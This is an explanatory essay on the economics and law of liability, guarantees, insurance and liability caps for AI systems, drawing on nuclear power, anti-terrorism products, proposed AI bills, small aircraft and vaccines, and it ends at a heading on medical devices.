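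One of its customers is the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, which claims to be the first firm with a policy based on the standard. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The policy covers voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. ElevenLabs says this gives businesses the confidence to use its agents in critical work. If so, the agents will be used more, and their failures could do more harm.

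Grossman anticipated the main difficulty with cover from an outside insurer, which is that its price may not reflect the seller's quality. He noticed that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the firm that sold him a burglar alarm, and he thought the seller should provide it so that the terms would vary with the seller's quality. Suppose, in the invoice example, that an insurer can't tell A from B and charges both 60 cents per invoice for $20 of cover, the average of their expected payments. A's total cost becomes $1.35 and B's $1.20, so the worse agent is cheaper again and neither vendor saves anything by improving. Kvist's airbag comparison therefore depends on whether AIUC's audits can tell vendors apart.

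Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, is closer to an alarm seller that also insures the house. It raised $10 million in October 2026, and Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes its plan to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would pay if its monitoring failed, so it has a stake in how well the monitoring works that the vendor of the underlying model doesn't have.

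This explains why guarantees sell. To learn whether they make AI more reliable, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without guarantees, as they have done for jet engines.

### When the price undoes the guarantee

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that guarantees make vendors build more reliable systems. The refund agent from the earlier example gets 1% of refunds wrong, at $40 each. The shop pays 6 cents per refund in fees and expects to lose another 40 cents to mistakes. If the vendor guarantees those losses, it will charge about 46 cents, so the shop's expected total cost stays the same.

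A guarantee may not change the vendor's reason to improve either, just as a cap may have no effect when customers are well informed. Halving the failure rate is worth 20 cents per refund. The vendor earns that through a higher price if the shop can see the improvement, or through smaller payments under a guarantee if it gave one.

According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used this sort of reasoning in 2010 to argue that the law should make firms pay only for harm to outsiders, since customers already shift the cost of their own harm to the firm through the price. Critics replied that outsiders can be hard to distinguish from customers, as with a smoker's family at home. The woman with the frozen bank account is more clearly an outsider, since she never negotiated a price.

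### One provider and many customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies the same question to AI. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Events happen in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with it separately over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
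4. The firms compete for customers.

The model concerns everyday accidents, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. At first only the firms pay for accidents. A firm's cost per unit sold is

**a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β**

where n is the provider's safety data and k the firm's own. The term b is the cost of accidents that training can reduce, a covers production and the accidents that no training would prevent, and β measures how quickly training helps. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general safety data transfers imperfectly to each firm's work.

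The provider still gains from safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it bears the whole cost of training the model and keeps only part of the benefit, since the firms bargain for the rest. Together, the firms would gain by paying the provider to make the model safer, but each negotiates alone.

Suppose there are ten firms on fixed subscriptions, the provider captures half the gains from each deal, a unit of safety data costs everyone the same, and ρ is one half. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider assembles 6.25 units of safety data, though 25 would be best for the group. If each firm wants an effective safety level of 8, it adds 5.5 units of its own, but would add only 3 if the provider assembled 25. Safety is 8 either way, but the provider's underinvestment costs money because ten firms each do work that the provider could have done once.

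Safety suffers when firms do no training of their own, as is probably true of a small shop that buys a finished agent. Safety then depends entirely on the provider's effort, which may still be too low. Competition pushes that effort up, because a firm will pay extra for safety that wins customers from its rivals, and such safety is worth more to the firm than to the industry.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. New liability adds to the avoidable accident cost, which raises investment directly. It can also add costs that no training would remove, and these shrink the profit that makes safety worth paying for. Investment follows the product of two quantities: the avoidable accident cost, and the gap between the most any customer would pay and the unavoidable cost of serving one. With invented figures in cents per unit sold:

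| New liability on the provider | Gap × avoidable cost | Safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 2 = 100 | – |
| 1 cent avoidable, 2 cents unavoidable | 48 × 3 = 144 | Rises |
| 0.05 cents avoidable, 2 cents unavoidable | 48 × 2.05 = 98.4 | Falls slightly |

If doubling the safety data halves the accidents, the middle row means 20% more investment. Tsoy concludes that the direct effect outweighs the loss of profit only when training can prevent most of the new costs. Otherwise investment falls, but this looks like a minor worry within Tsoy's model. Tsoy assumes that AI saves firms only a little compared with the gap, and firms would stop using AI if unavoidable liability exceeded that saving. So the gap can never shrink by much, and neither can investment as long as firms keep using AI.

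But a guarantee usually moves an existing loss from the customer to the vendor rather than creating new liability. Tsoy finds that in this case the provider raises its fee, and safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. Tsoy also finds that competition among providers lowers fees but leaves investment unchanged.

### When buyers cannot see reliability

This neutral result depends on buyers seeing how much safety training the provider has done before they agree a fee, as the firms in Tsoy's model do. If they couldn't, the fee wouldn't rise with the provider's effort, and a provider free of liability would do no extra training. A guarantee would give it a reason to train more, because training would reduce what it pays out even if buyers didn't notice the improvement. Likewise, a shop that can't see the refund agent's lower failure rate won't pay 20 cents for it, but a vendor that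 owes the shop for every mistake still saves the 20 cents.

The model with a liable provider also makes the generous assumption that the provider and firm agree on how much safety work the firm will do. Real vendors can't easily observe whether a shop checks its refunds, which leaves room for two-sided moral hazard.

Buyers who can't judge how reliable a product is may also refuse the guarantee that would help them. Wehrt reports Spence's result that a competitive market offers no warranties if buyers systematically underestimate failures and don't mind risk. Suppose the shop believes the agent gets 0.25% of refunds wrong when the true figure is 1%. The shop values the guarantee at 10 cents per refund, but the vendor needs 40 cents to provide it, so the shop turns it down. Armilla says its buyers are sceptical of vendors' claims, and a buyer who fears an error rate of 2% would pay the 40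 cents. Voluntary guarantees will therefore spread first among customers who already worry about failures.

Compulsory liability avoids this problem because buyers can't decline it. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that compulsory strict liability produces the right accident rate even when buyers underestimate the danger. In a competitive industry it also produces the right amount of use, because the price includes the cost of accidents. But a seller with market power already sells too little, and strict liability doesn't correct that. If the seller has enough market power, a fault rule does better, which matters for AI because it has few leading model developers.

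Guarantees can mislead as well as inform. *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* argues, with supporting evidence from television infomercials, that sellers can exploit buyers who miss the fine print and so overestimate a product's quality. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) considers buyers who never claim. If only one in five of vendor B's customers claimed after a failure, its $20 promise would cost 20 cents per invoice instead of $1, and B could offer it at a profit.

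Business customers read contracts more carefully than people who buy from infomercials, and they have more reason to claim. But a guarantee on average accuracy can miss the failures that buyers find hardest to see. If the fraudsters who took $400,000 from the shop had taken $400 at a time, they would have received a thousand wrong refunds, or 0.1% of the year's million. A vendor that promised 99% accuracy, and delivered 99.5% apart from the fraud, would owe the shop nothing.

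## The case that caps let useful technology reach its users

A vendor that pays for all the harm its product does, but collects only part of the good, will hold back products that people would be better off having. Defenders of caps start from this point. Take again the firm whose system could cause a $100 million accident, with a yearly probability that halves from 4% to 2%, 1% and then 0.5%. The firm earns $600,000 a year from the system, but its users may gain much more than they pay. The best launch date for everybody together is the first year in which all the gains exceed the expected harm. It depends on the users' extra gain, while the firm's own choice doesn't:

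| Users' yearly gain beyond the price | Best launch date | Launch with full liability | Launch with a $20 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 3 years | After 3 years | After 1 year |
| $0.5 million | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 1 year |
| $2 million | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 1 year |
| $4 million | At once | After 3 years | After 1 year |

With full liability, the firm launches too late in every row except the first. The cap leads to the right launch date only in the third row. A legislator who doesn't know how much users gain from the product can therefore easily set a cap that brings it out too soon.

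Liability can also keep a product off the market permanently. Suppose the system stops improving when the probability of an accident reaches 1%, so the expected harm stays at $1 million a year. A fully liable firm that earns $600,000 a year from the product would never launch it. If users would gain $2 million a year, society loses a net $1.6 million each year the product is unavailable.

The case for a cap is strongest when a product's benefits go to people who don't buy it. A driverless car that brakes in time spares a pedestrian who pays the manufacturer nothing, yet the manufacturer must pay for the pedestrians its cars hit. If customers gain $2 million and recognise the benefit, the vendor could charge them enough to cover the accidents without needing a cap. The case is therefore weak for the refund agent, whose benefits go almost entirely to the shop that buys it.

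The economists Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser modelled the launch decision for smart products such as self-driving cars, using figures from the American car market. In their model, safety improves only as the firm invests in it over time, and liability affects both that investment and the launch date. A firm that must pay for accidents has a reason to hold the car back until it is safer. But a later launch postpones the sales that repay the investment, and a firm that expects little profit has less reason to invest. Suppose each halving of the risk in the example cost the firm $500,000. Under full liability it would spend $1.5 million before earning anything, and then earn only $100,000 a year after expected accident costs. It would probably give up before building the safer version.

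A cap has the opposite weakness, because the $20 million cap that brings the launch forward also leads the firm to skip the $1 million of testing that would have been worth doing. A legislator can try to get both the earlier launch and the testing by giving the cap only to firms that meet safety conditions. American nuclear power has operated under this kind of arrangement since 1957.

### The nuclear bargain

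Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors, but utilities and reactor suppliers feared an accident that would cost more than they owned. So Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the limits were crucial in establishing the industry, which still regards them as a precondition for building any new reactor.

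The money for victims comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Levy after the accident | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158.0 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on the levy | The same owners, about $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress decides otherwise | No set amount |

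The ceiling is therefore about $16.3 billion per accident. Victims might have to wait for much of it, because owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting the full levy would take more than six years.

In return, the owners accept obligations that no AI vendor has. They take on all liability for damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owners also give up most of their legal defences. New reactors can join the scheme until 31 December 2065, under a 40-year extension that Congress passed in 2024. Reactors already in it keep their protection for as long as they operate.

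Taxpayers at first carried much more of the risk of nuclear accidents. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* reports that the original liability ceiling for civilian reactors was $560 million, of which private insurers provided only $60 million and the government covered the rest. Today the industry pays for everything up to the ceiling, but the old arrangement still applies to reactors of less than 100 megawatts. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays the remainder up to the same $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, and one such policy would cover all six. The newest designs therefore get the most public support, for the same reason the first reactors did.

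The largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had cover available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and insurers paid about $71 million in total. Supporters of the law can fairly cite the speed of those first payments, since an ordinary lawsuit would have taken years.

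That bill came to only half of the $140 million of private insurance then available. No American accident has gone beyond this first layer of coverage, so the cap has never reduced a payment. But the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. If a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, compensation for about $74 billion of it would be up to Congress.

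### What the ceiling is worth to reactor owners

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. The subsidy's value per reactor is the yearly probability of an accident whose losses exceed the cap, multiplied by the average loss above the cap. If that average is $74 billion, the subsidy is $7.4 million a year when such an accident happens once in 10,000 years of running a reactor, and $74,000 a year when it happens once in a million.

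Published estimates vary almost as widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated about $22 million per reactor per year under the law as amended in 1988. They inferred the cost of huge accidents from what insurers charged to cover smaller ones. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office put the figure at roughly $600,000 in 2008. Inflation can't explain the drop, because it would have made the later figures higher.

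The estimates differ because nobody has data on the very large accidents that matter here. Insurance prices reflect the risk of losses of a few hundred million dollars, and economists must guess how quickly that risk falls as losses grow to $100 billion. Slightly different guesses change the estimate many times over, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of these numbers as the cost of the law.

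Even the highest figure is small beside the value of the electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces nearly eight billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $22 million comes to about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A subsidy that small would hardly affect whether anybody builds a reactor if investors judged a disaster by its average cost, but they probably don't. A lender who could lose everything may refuse to lend, and no insurer sells unlimited cover at any price. A cap can therefore strongly affect whether a technology appears while costing the public little on average. This is the best argument for caps. The low average cost also suggests that the government could have charged owners for the protection without making nuclear power much more expensive.

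All three estimates also measure the subsidy against an owner that could pay any judgment, but no such owner exists. Suppose a company has one reactor and $10 billion of other assets. Without the law, victims of a $90 billion accident could collect at most $10 billion, and other creditors would compete for it. With the law, they can collect $16.3 billion. But the most the company itself would pay the public drops from $10 billion to $166 million, the same maximum that applies to owners of reactors not involved in the accident. The law improves compensation but weakens each owner's incentive to prevent accidents, though the owner would still lose the reactor.

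### Inspectors who came with the insurance

The levy gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, and the insurers worry too. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The average site paid about $1.5 million for this layer in 2025.

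After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require separate insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the utilities own, is the only insurer that provides it. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators inspect one another's plants. These rules make it very hard to run a commercial reactor without accepting inspection by other operators.

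The institute has used that power against a utility that ignored its warnings, according to Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which Trout cites. The institute took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The liability ceiling deserves only part of the credit. It was 22 years old when the operators set up the institute. The mutual insures the owners' own property, for which they never had a cap. A country could require that kind of insurance and inspection without limiting anybody's liability to the public. The ceiling more clearly helps the first layer of insurance, because insurers can pool their money more easily when the maximum is known.

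### Trout's version for AI

In 2024, Trout proposed a similar arrangement for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of weapons of mass destruction or the kind of victim. The developer of the underlying model would be strictly liable to outsiders for these events. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims couldn't sue the deployer. The law would cap the liability and make developers insure against it.

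A cap usually weakens care, but Trout expects his to strengthen it, because bankruptcy already caps every firm's liability at what the firm owns. If a legal cap is far higher than that, it takes away nothing that victims could have collected. The compulsory insurance then makes the firm pay in advance for harm beyond its assets. The firm with $20 million that could do $100 million of harm shows how this would work. It can spend $1 million on testing to cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 0.5%:

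| Arrangement | What the testing saves the firm | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $0.3 million | No |
| $80 million cap, compulsory insurance priced by risk | $1.2 million | Yes |
| $80 million cap, compulsory insurance at one price for all | Nothing | No |

The capped firm in the middle row takes more care than the uncapped firm above it. But the proposal depends on insurers being able to tell whether a developer has done the testing. If they can't, as in the bottom row, insurance removes even the weak reason for care that the firm had before.

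Trout also expects insurance to restrain founders who underrate the danger and would skip the testing even with unlimited liability, because an insurer that prices the risk correctly would charge them for it whatever they believe. He thinks insurers would also have to study how AI accidents could happen, since they would have no record of past ones, and would have to pool their money. A pool has more reason to fund safety research because it has no competitors who could copy the results.

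Trout gives two main reasons for capping liability. He thinks that without a cap, premiums would be too high for a technology that may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it. He also thinks very high liability stops adding to safety, and he expects that beyond something like $200 billion, developers would do less without taking more care.

The nuclear model would be hard to copy because the amounts for AI are so much larger. Trout's later work put the most insurance that one company can buy at roughly $20 billion. If the cap were $200 billion and six developers shared the other $180 billion through a levy like the nuclear one, each would owe $30 billion after another developer's disaster, compared with $166 million per reactor for a nuclear owner. OpenAI, which is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, could hardly promise that. Trout suggests that governments might cover what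 private insurers can't, which would put taxpayers roughly where they stood with nuclear power in 1957.

A single cap also affects developers differently. Alphabet has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $200 billion cap might be lower than what it could pay. The cap would then weaken Alphabet's incentive to take care, as liability caps ordinarily do, so the reasoning works best for start-ups.

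Making the developer exclusively liable also has a drawback. Trout relies on research finding that deployers can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous, and he concludes that the developer should be liable for disasters. But a deployer still decides whether to connect an agent to a calendar or a chemical plant, and it has less reason to avoid the more dangerous use if it owes nothing when the agent causes a catastrophe.

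Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects to the comparison with nuclear power. He argues that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such consensus about AI (PPC Land, 2026). He said that if the government took on the worst AI risks without comparable regulation, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". Trout expects the insurers' research to make good rules easier to write, and doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation. But a government that grants the cap first has no guarantee that the research will follow.

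### Vetting a product before protecting it

The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the 11 September attacks, gives liability protection to particular products. It covers technology and services meant to prevent or respond to terrorism, such as bomb detectors and stadium security. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines evidence that the product works. The department also considers whether the liability risk is so large that the seller probably wouldn't sell the product without protection. The case for a cap depends on that second question, and few other laws require anyone to answer it.

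A seller that passes must carry as much insurance as the department requires, and its liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack is capped at that amount. The department can't require so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. For some products, it also grants a defence that claimants can defeat mainly by proving that the seller deceived the department.

Nobody knows how well this would work after a large attack. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts asked courts to rule that it owed the victims nothing because its security contractor had the Act's protection. The Act requires the government to declare an attack an act of terrorism, which it had never done for the shooting. MGM settled for as much as $800 million before any court decided the question.

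### What the AI bills ask in return

Two American bills would shield AI developers from liability in exchange for publishing information. The U.S. Congress's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (the RISE Act) concerns mistakes in professional work, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, concerns catastrophes. Both go further than a cap, because a shielded developer would pay nothing.

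| | What the firm gets | What it must do | Money set aside for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | A ceiling of about $16.3 billion per accident | Hold a licence, buy insurance, join the levy, give up most defences | Up to the ceiling |
| SAFETY Act | A ceiling equal to its required insurance | Pass a government review, carry the insurance | Up to the ceiling |
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Publish how the product works and where it fails | None |
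| SB 3444 | Immunity for catastrophes | Publish a safety plan and a summary of test results | None |

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to pair a liability shield for AI developers with transparency requirements. The bill applies when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer must publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results and known limits. It must also publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden text the model receives before each conversation. It can withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must give written reasons. The shield doesn't cover recklessness or fraud.

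Lummis argues that the bill avoids blanket immunity and lets professionals make informed choices. According to PYMNTS, she also said it makes them "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability is holding back useful tools.

The disclosure could give developers some of the incentive to improve safety that liability does. If doctors can see which product makes fewer mistakes, they will pay more for it, and its developer will profit from improving it. Buyers' ignorance is a main reason the market fails to reward safety, so accepting less liability in return for disclosure is better than it first appears. But the developer writes its own model card, and the standard is whatever its competitors publish. The patient doesn't choose the product and can collect damages only from the doctor.

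The bill also gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new fault. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its product misreads a dosage table, and a doctor relying on the product poisons a patient on 20 March. The developer keeps its immunity unless its failure to disclose the fault counts as reckless. Even after the deadline, it loses immunity only if the missing update caused the harm.

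The RISE Act has made no progress in Congress. On 3 August 2026, eight months after the bill's proposed effective date, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. A rival bill from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, which would make developers and deployers liable for harm, had got no further.

SB 3444 is much more generous to developers. It would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm involves at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million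 of computing.

The bill sets light conditions for the liability shield. The developer must publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results with the release. The shield doesn't depend on following the plan after release, and nobody outside the company has to check. A developer can skip both documents if it expects no material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. The bill doesn't require insurance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that compulsory cover would be a decent step because insurers would try to work out the risks.

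The threshold creates a strange incentive, because a developer would face ordinary lawsuits for carelessly injuring 99 people but none for carelessly injuring 100. The Future of Life Institute's bill does the reverse, imposing strict liability starting at nearly the same size of disaster.

In April 2026 OpenAI testified for the bill. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting the technology reach people and businesses in Illinois. The company also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports equally strong criticism from two law professors. Weil called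 the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the company's state of mind and that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard.

By May OpenAI had changed its position and told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield, according to a report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The company said it had backed the bill for its other provisions and had been silent on the shield. Even the sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had said that sweeping relief was highly unlikely to survive. The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

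Illinois then imposed stronger safety duties without offering the shield. Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It requires the largest developers to follow a published safety plan and, for the first time in any state, to undergo yearly outside audits. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. This weakens the argument that governments must trade away liability to get safety work, at least when the work costs developers little compared with what they already spend. It doesn't weaken the argument for nuclear power, where companies said they wouldn't build at all without a cap.

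Federal proposals still include liability shields. Proskauer, a law firm, describes a White House framework that asks Congress for something like a shield for developers when other people use their models unlawfully. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a federal draft of June 2026 would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year and would shield the auditors. An auditor worth a few million dollars might refuse to examine a model that could do billions in damage unless the law limited its liability. But that protection would also give the auditor less to lose from a careless audit.

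## Whether a limited loss speeds adoption

American utilities refused to build nuclear reactors without a liability cap, and built them once Congress had granted one. That is consistent with caps speeding adoption, but nobody knows what the utilities would have done if Congress had not granted the cap. The evidence is better for small aircraft, vaccines, medical implants and farming, where researchers have sales records, comparison groups or, in farming, experiments.

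### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

General aviation is civil flying outside the airlines, including recreational and corporate flights. American factories shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits for the decline. Courts had begun in the 1960s to hold them liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Because aircraft last for decades, a firm could face a claim over one it had sold in the 1940s.

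Many of those claims seem to have been weak. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) describes a study by Beech, one of the three big makers, of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators traced none of them to a design or manufacturing defect, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. In 1986 Cessna, the largest maker, stopped building piston aircraft, the propeller planes that most private pilots fly. Piper, the third, filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

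The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars lawsuits against an aircraft's manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after its first delivery, if the aircraft has fewer than 20 seats and isn't carrying scheduled passengers. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. People who weren't aboard the aircraft can still sue, as can patients on medical flights, buyers with a longer written warranty, and anyone who can show that the manufacturer hid safety information from the regulator. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) calculates from the aircraft register that, despite these exceptions, 65% of the fleet was already old enough for the limit to apply on the day the law passed.

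Four months later Cessna decided to build a new factory for piston aircraft, and it opened in July 1996. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995. The manufacturers' trade association, GAMA, publishes the shipments of American-made aircraft (its totals also include turboprops), and GAMA's *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026) supplies the last row:

| Year | Piston aircraft | Business jets | All types | Context |
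|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,032 | 231 | 17,811 | Peak |
| 1982 | 3,549 | 259 | 4,266 | Deep recession |
| 1986 | 1,123 | 122 | 1,495 | Cessna stops piston production |
| 1994 | 499 | 222 | 929 | The law passes |
| 2000 | 1,913 | 588 | 2,816 | Long economic boom |
| 2006 | 2,287 | 604 | 3,147 | Highest piston figure since the law |
| 2009 | 802 | 514 | 1,585 | Financial crisis |
| 2025 | 1,290 | 580 | 2,316 | Latest full year |

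Supporters of the law point to the fourth and fifth rows, in which shipments triple, but the other rows fit their case less well. Four-fifths of the fall from 1978 to 1994 had happened by 1982, before any of the big three gave up. Between 2006 and 2009, piston shipments fell by 65% although the law did not change.

### How much the economy explains

Business jets give a rough check. The 1994 law covered them too, but lawsuits had always mattered less to their makers, because professional pilots fly them and the profit on each is larger. Jet shipments grew by a factor of 2.6 between 1994 and 2000. If piston shipments had grown at the same rate from their 1994 level of 499, they would have reached about 1,320 in 2000. They reached 1,913, so something specific to piston aircraft accounts for about 590 of the 1,414 extra planes, or two in five. The comparison probably understates the law's effect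 a little, since jets also gained from fractional ownership, in which several companies share one plane. But a reopened factory starts from almost nothing, and some rebound from such a low level was likely anyway.

GAO asked six experts what had caused the recovery, and they rated the law as the top cause. Two of the six represented the manufacturers' and pilots' associations, which had both wanted the law. The panel attributed most of the earlier slump to the price of new aircraft, and also cited recessions, fuel and maintenance costs, and growing interest in boats and sports cars. Factories had shipped so many planes in the 1970s, each of which could last about 30 years, that buyers could easily find a cheap used one. Between 1989 and 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes built from kits than built by traditional factories, which suggests that many people still wanted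 to fly but found new factory-built planes too expensive.

Lawsuits added to that price, but the manufacturers' best-known figure is too high. They said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft. The average new single-engine plane cost nearly $112,000 in 1990, only about $57,000 more in real terms than in 1975, so buyers can't have paid the full amount on top of the 1975 price.

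The liability cost per plane was so high partly because manufacturers were shipping so few planes. The industry's claims and legal costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, or about $140,000 for each of the 1,495 aircraft shipped in 1986. If the industry had shipped 15,449 aircraft that year, as it did in 1976, the same costs would have come to about $13,600 each, roughly a tenth as much.

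A manufacturer is liable for its old planes whether or not it builds new ones. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during the eight years in which it made no piston aircraft. So relief from old claims shouldn't by itself make a new plane more profitable.

For a new plane, the law removes only the liability that would arise after 18 years. Suppose lawsuits cost the maker an average of $2,000 a year for each plane over a 30-year life, and the maker discounts future costs at 10% a year. On the day of sale, those costs have a present value of about $18,900, and the years after the eighteenth account for only $2,450 of it, or 13%.

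The later evidence fits that arithmetic. Thomas Haines, a former editor at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), recalls in its *Looking back, looking forward* that most companies reported only minimal falls in their insurance costs after 1994. The average new piston aircraft cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation. Cessna's general counsel said that a 1997 model of its best-known plane, the 172, was $3,000 cheaper in real terms than the 1986 one, but that is far less than $70,000.

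Cessna may well have resumed production because it had publicly promised to, even if the financial case had barely changed. Its chief executive had told the industry that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was "the sole reason" its production lines were closed, and he had pledged to reopen them if Congress acted. Haines gives two better reasons. First, insurance became predictable, which matters to a firm that has had to insure itself, as Cessna did for the first $50 million of claims each year. Second, makers had been afraid to put new safety features on new planes, in case the owners of old planes sued over not having them. Liability for old planes therefore did affect new ones, and the 18-year limit removed much of that liability.

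New firms are weaker evidence for this effect. Haines credits the law with encouraging Cirrus, which brought modern designs to the market. But Cirrus had no old planes to be sued over, and it delivered its first aircraft in 1999, so the law couldn't protect it from any claim until 2017. If anything, the law helped its older rivals. Cirrus's three piston models now make up 691 of the 1,290 American piston shipments.

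The shield most likely brought Cessna back some years earlier than the boom alone would have, and accounted for some of the extra planes. But piston shipments in 2000 were still only a ninth of their 1978 level, because used planes, high prices and a shrinking number of pilots held down sales. Helland and Tabarrok also found that owners who had lost the right to sue flew less.

### Vaccines and a feared loss 200 times sales

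Vaccine makers faced much more liability, relative to their revenue, than aircraft makers did. Parents sued them over brain injuries that they blamed on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), there were nine such lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

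Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme that pays children injured by vaccines from a fund, without requiring them to prove fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families must apply to the scheme before they can sue a manufacturer. Unlike the bills that would shield AI developers in return for publishing documents, the scheme still pays the injured person, and vaccine buyers cover that payment in advance.

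*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), by the economist Amy Finkelstein, examines how such policies affected research. It covers three changes that made particular vaccines more profitable to sell: the 1986 scheme, a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, would pay for flu jabs. Finkelstein compared the number of clinical trials for vaccines against the affected diseases with the number for diseases that no policy had touched. Trials for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold.

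Advocates of liability shields should quote that number carefully, because two of the three policies worked by increasing vaccine sales and had nothing to do with lawsuits. Finkelstein's method treats all three as increases in expected profit, which makes sense for her question. Her study is therefore good evidence that vaccine companies respond to profit, and that protection from lawsuits is one way to provide it. The study doesn't show that protection from lawsuits alone would have multiplied the trials by as much.

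### Medical devices, where caps cut both ways

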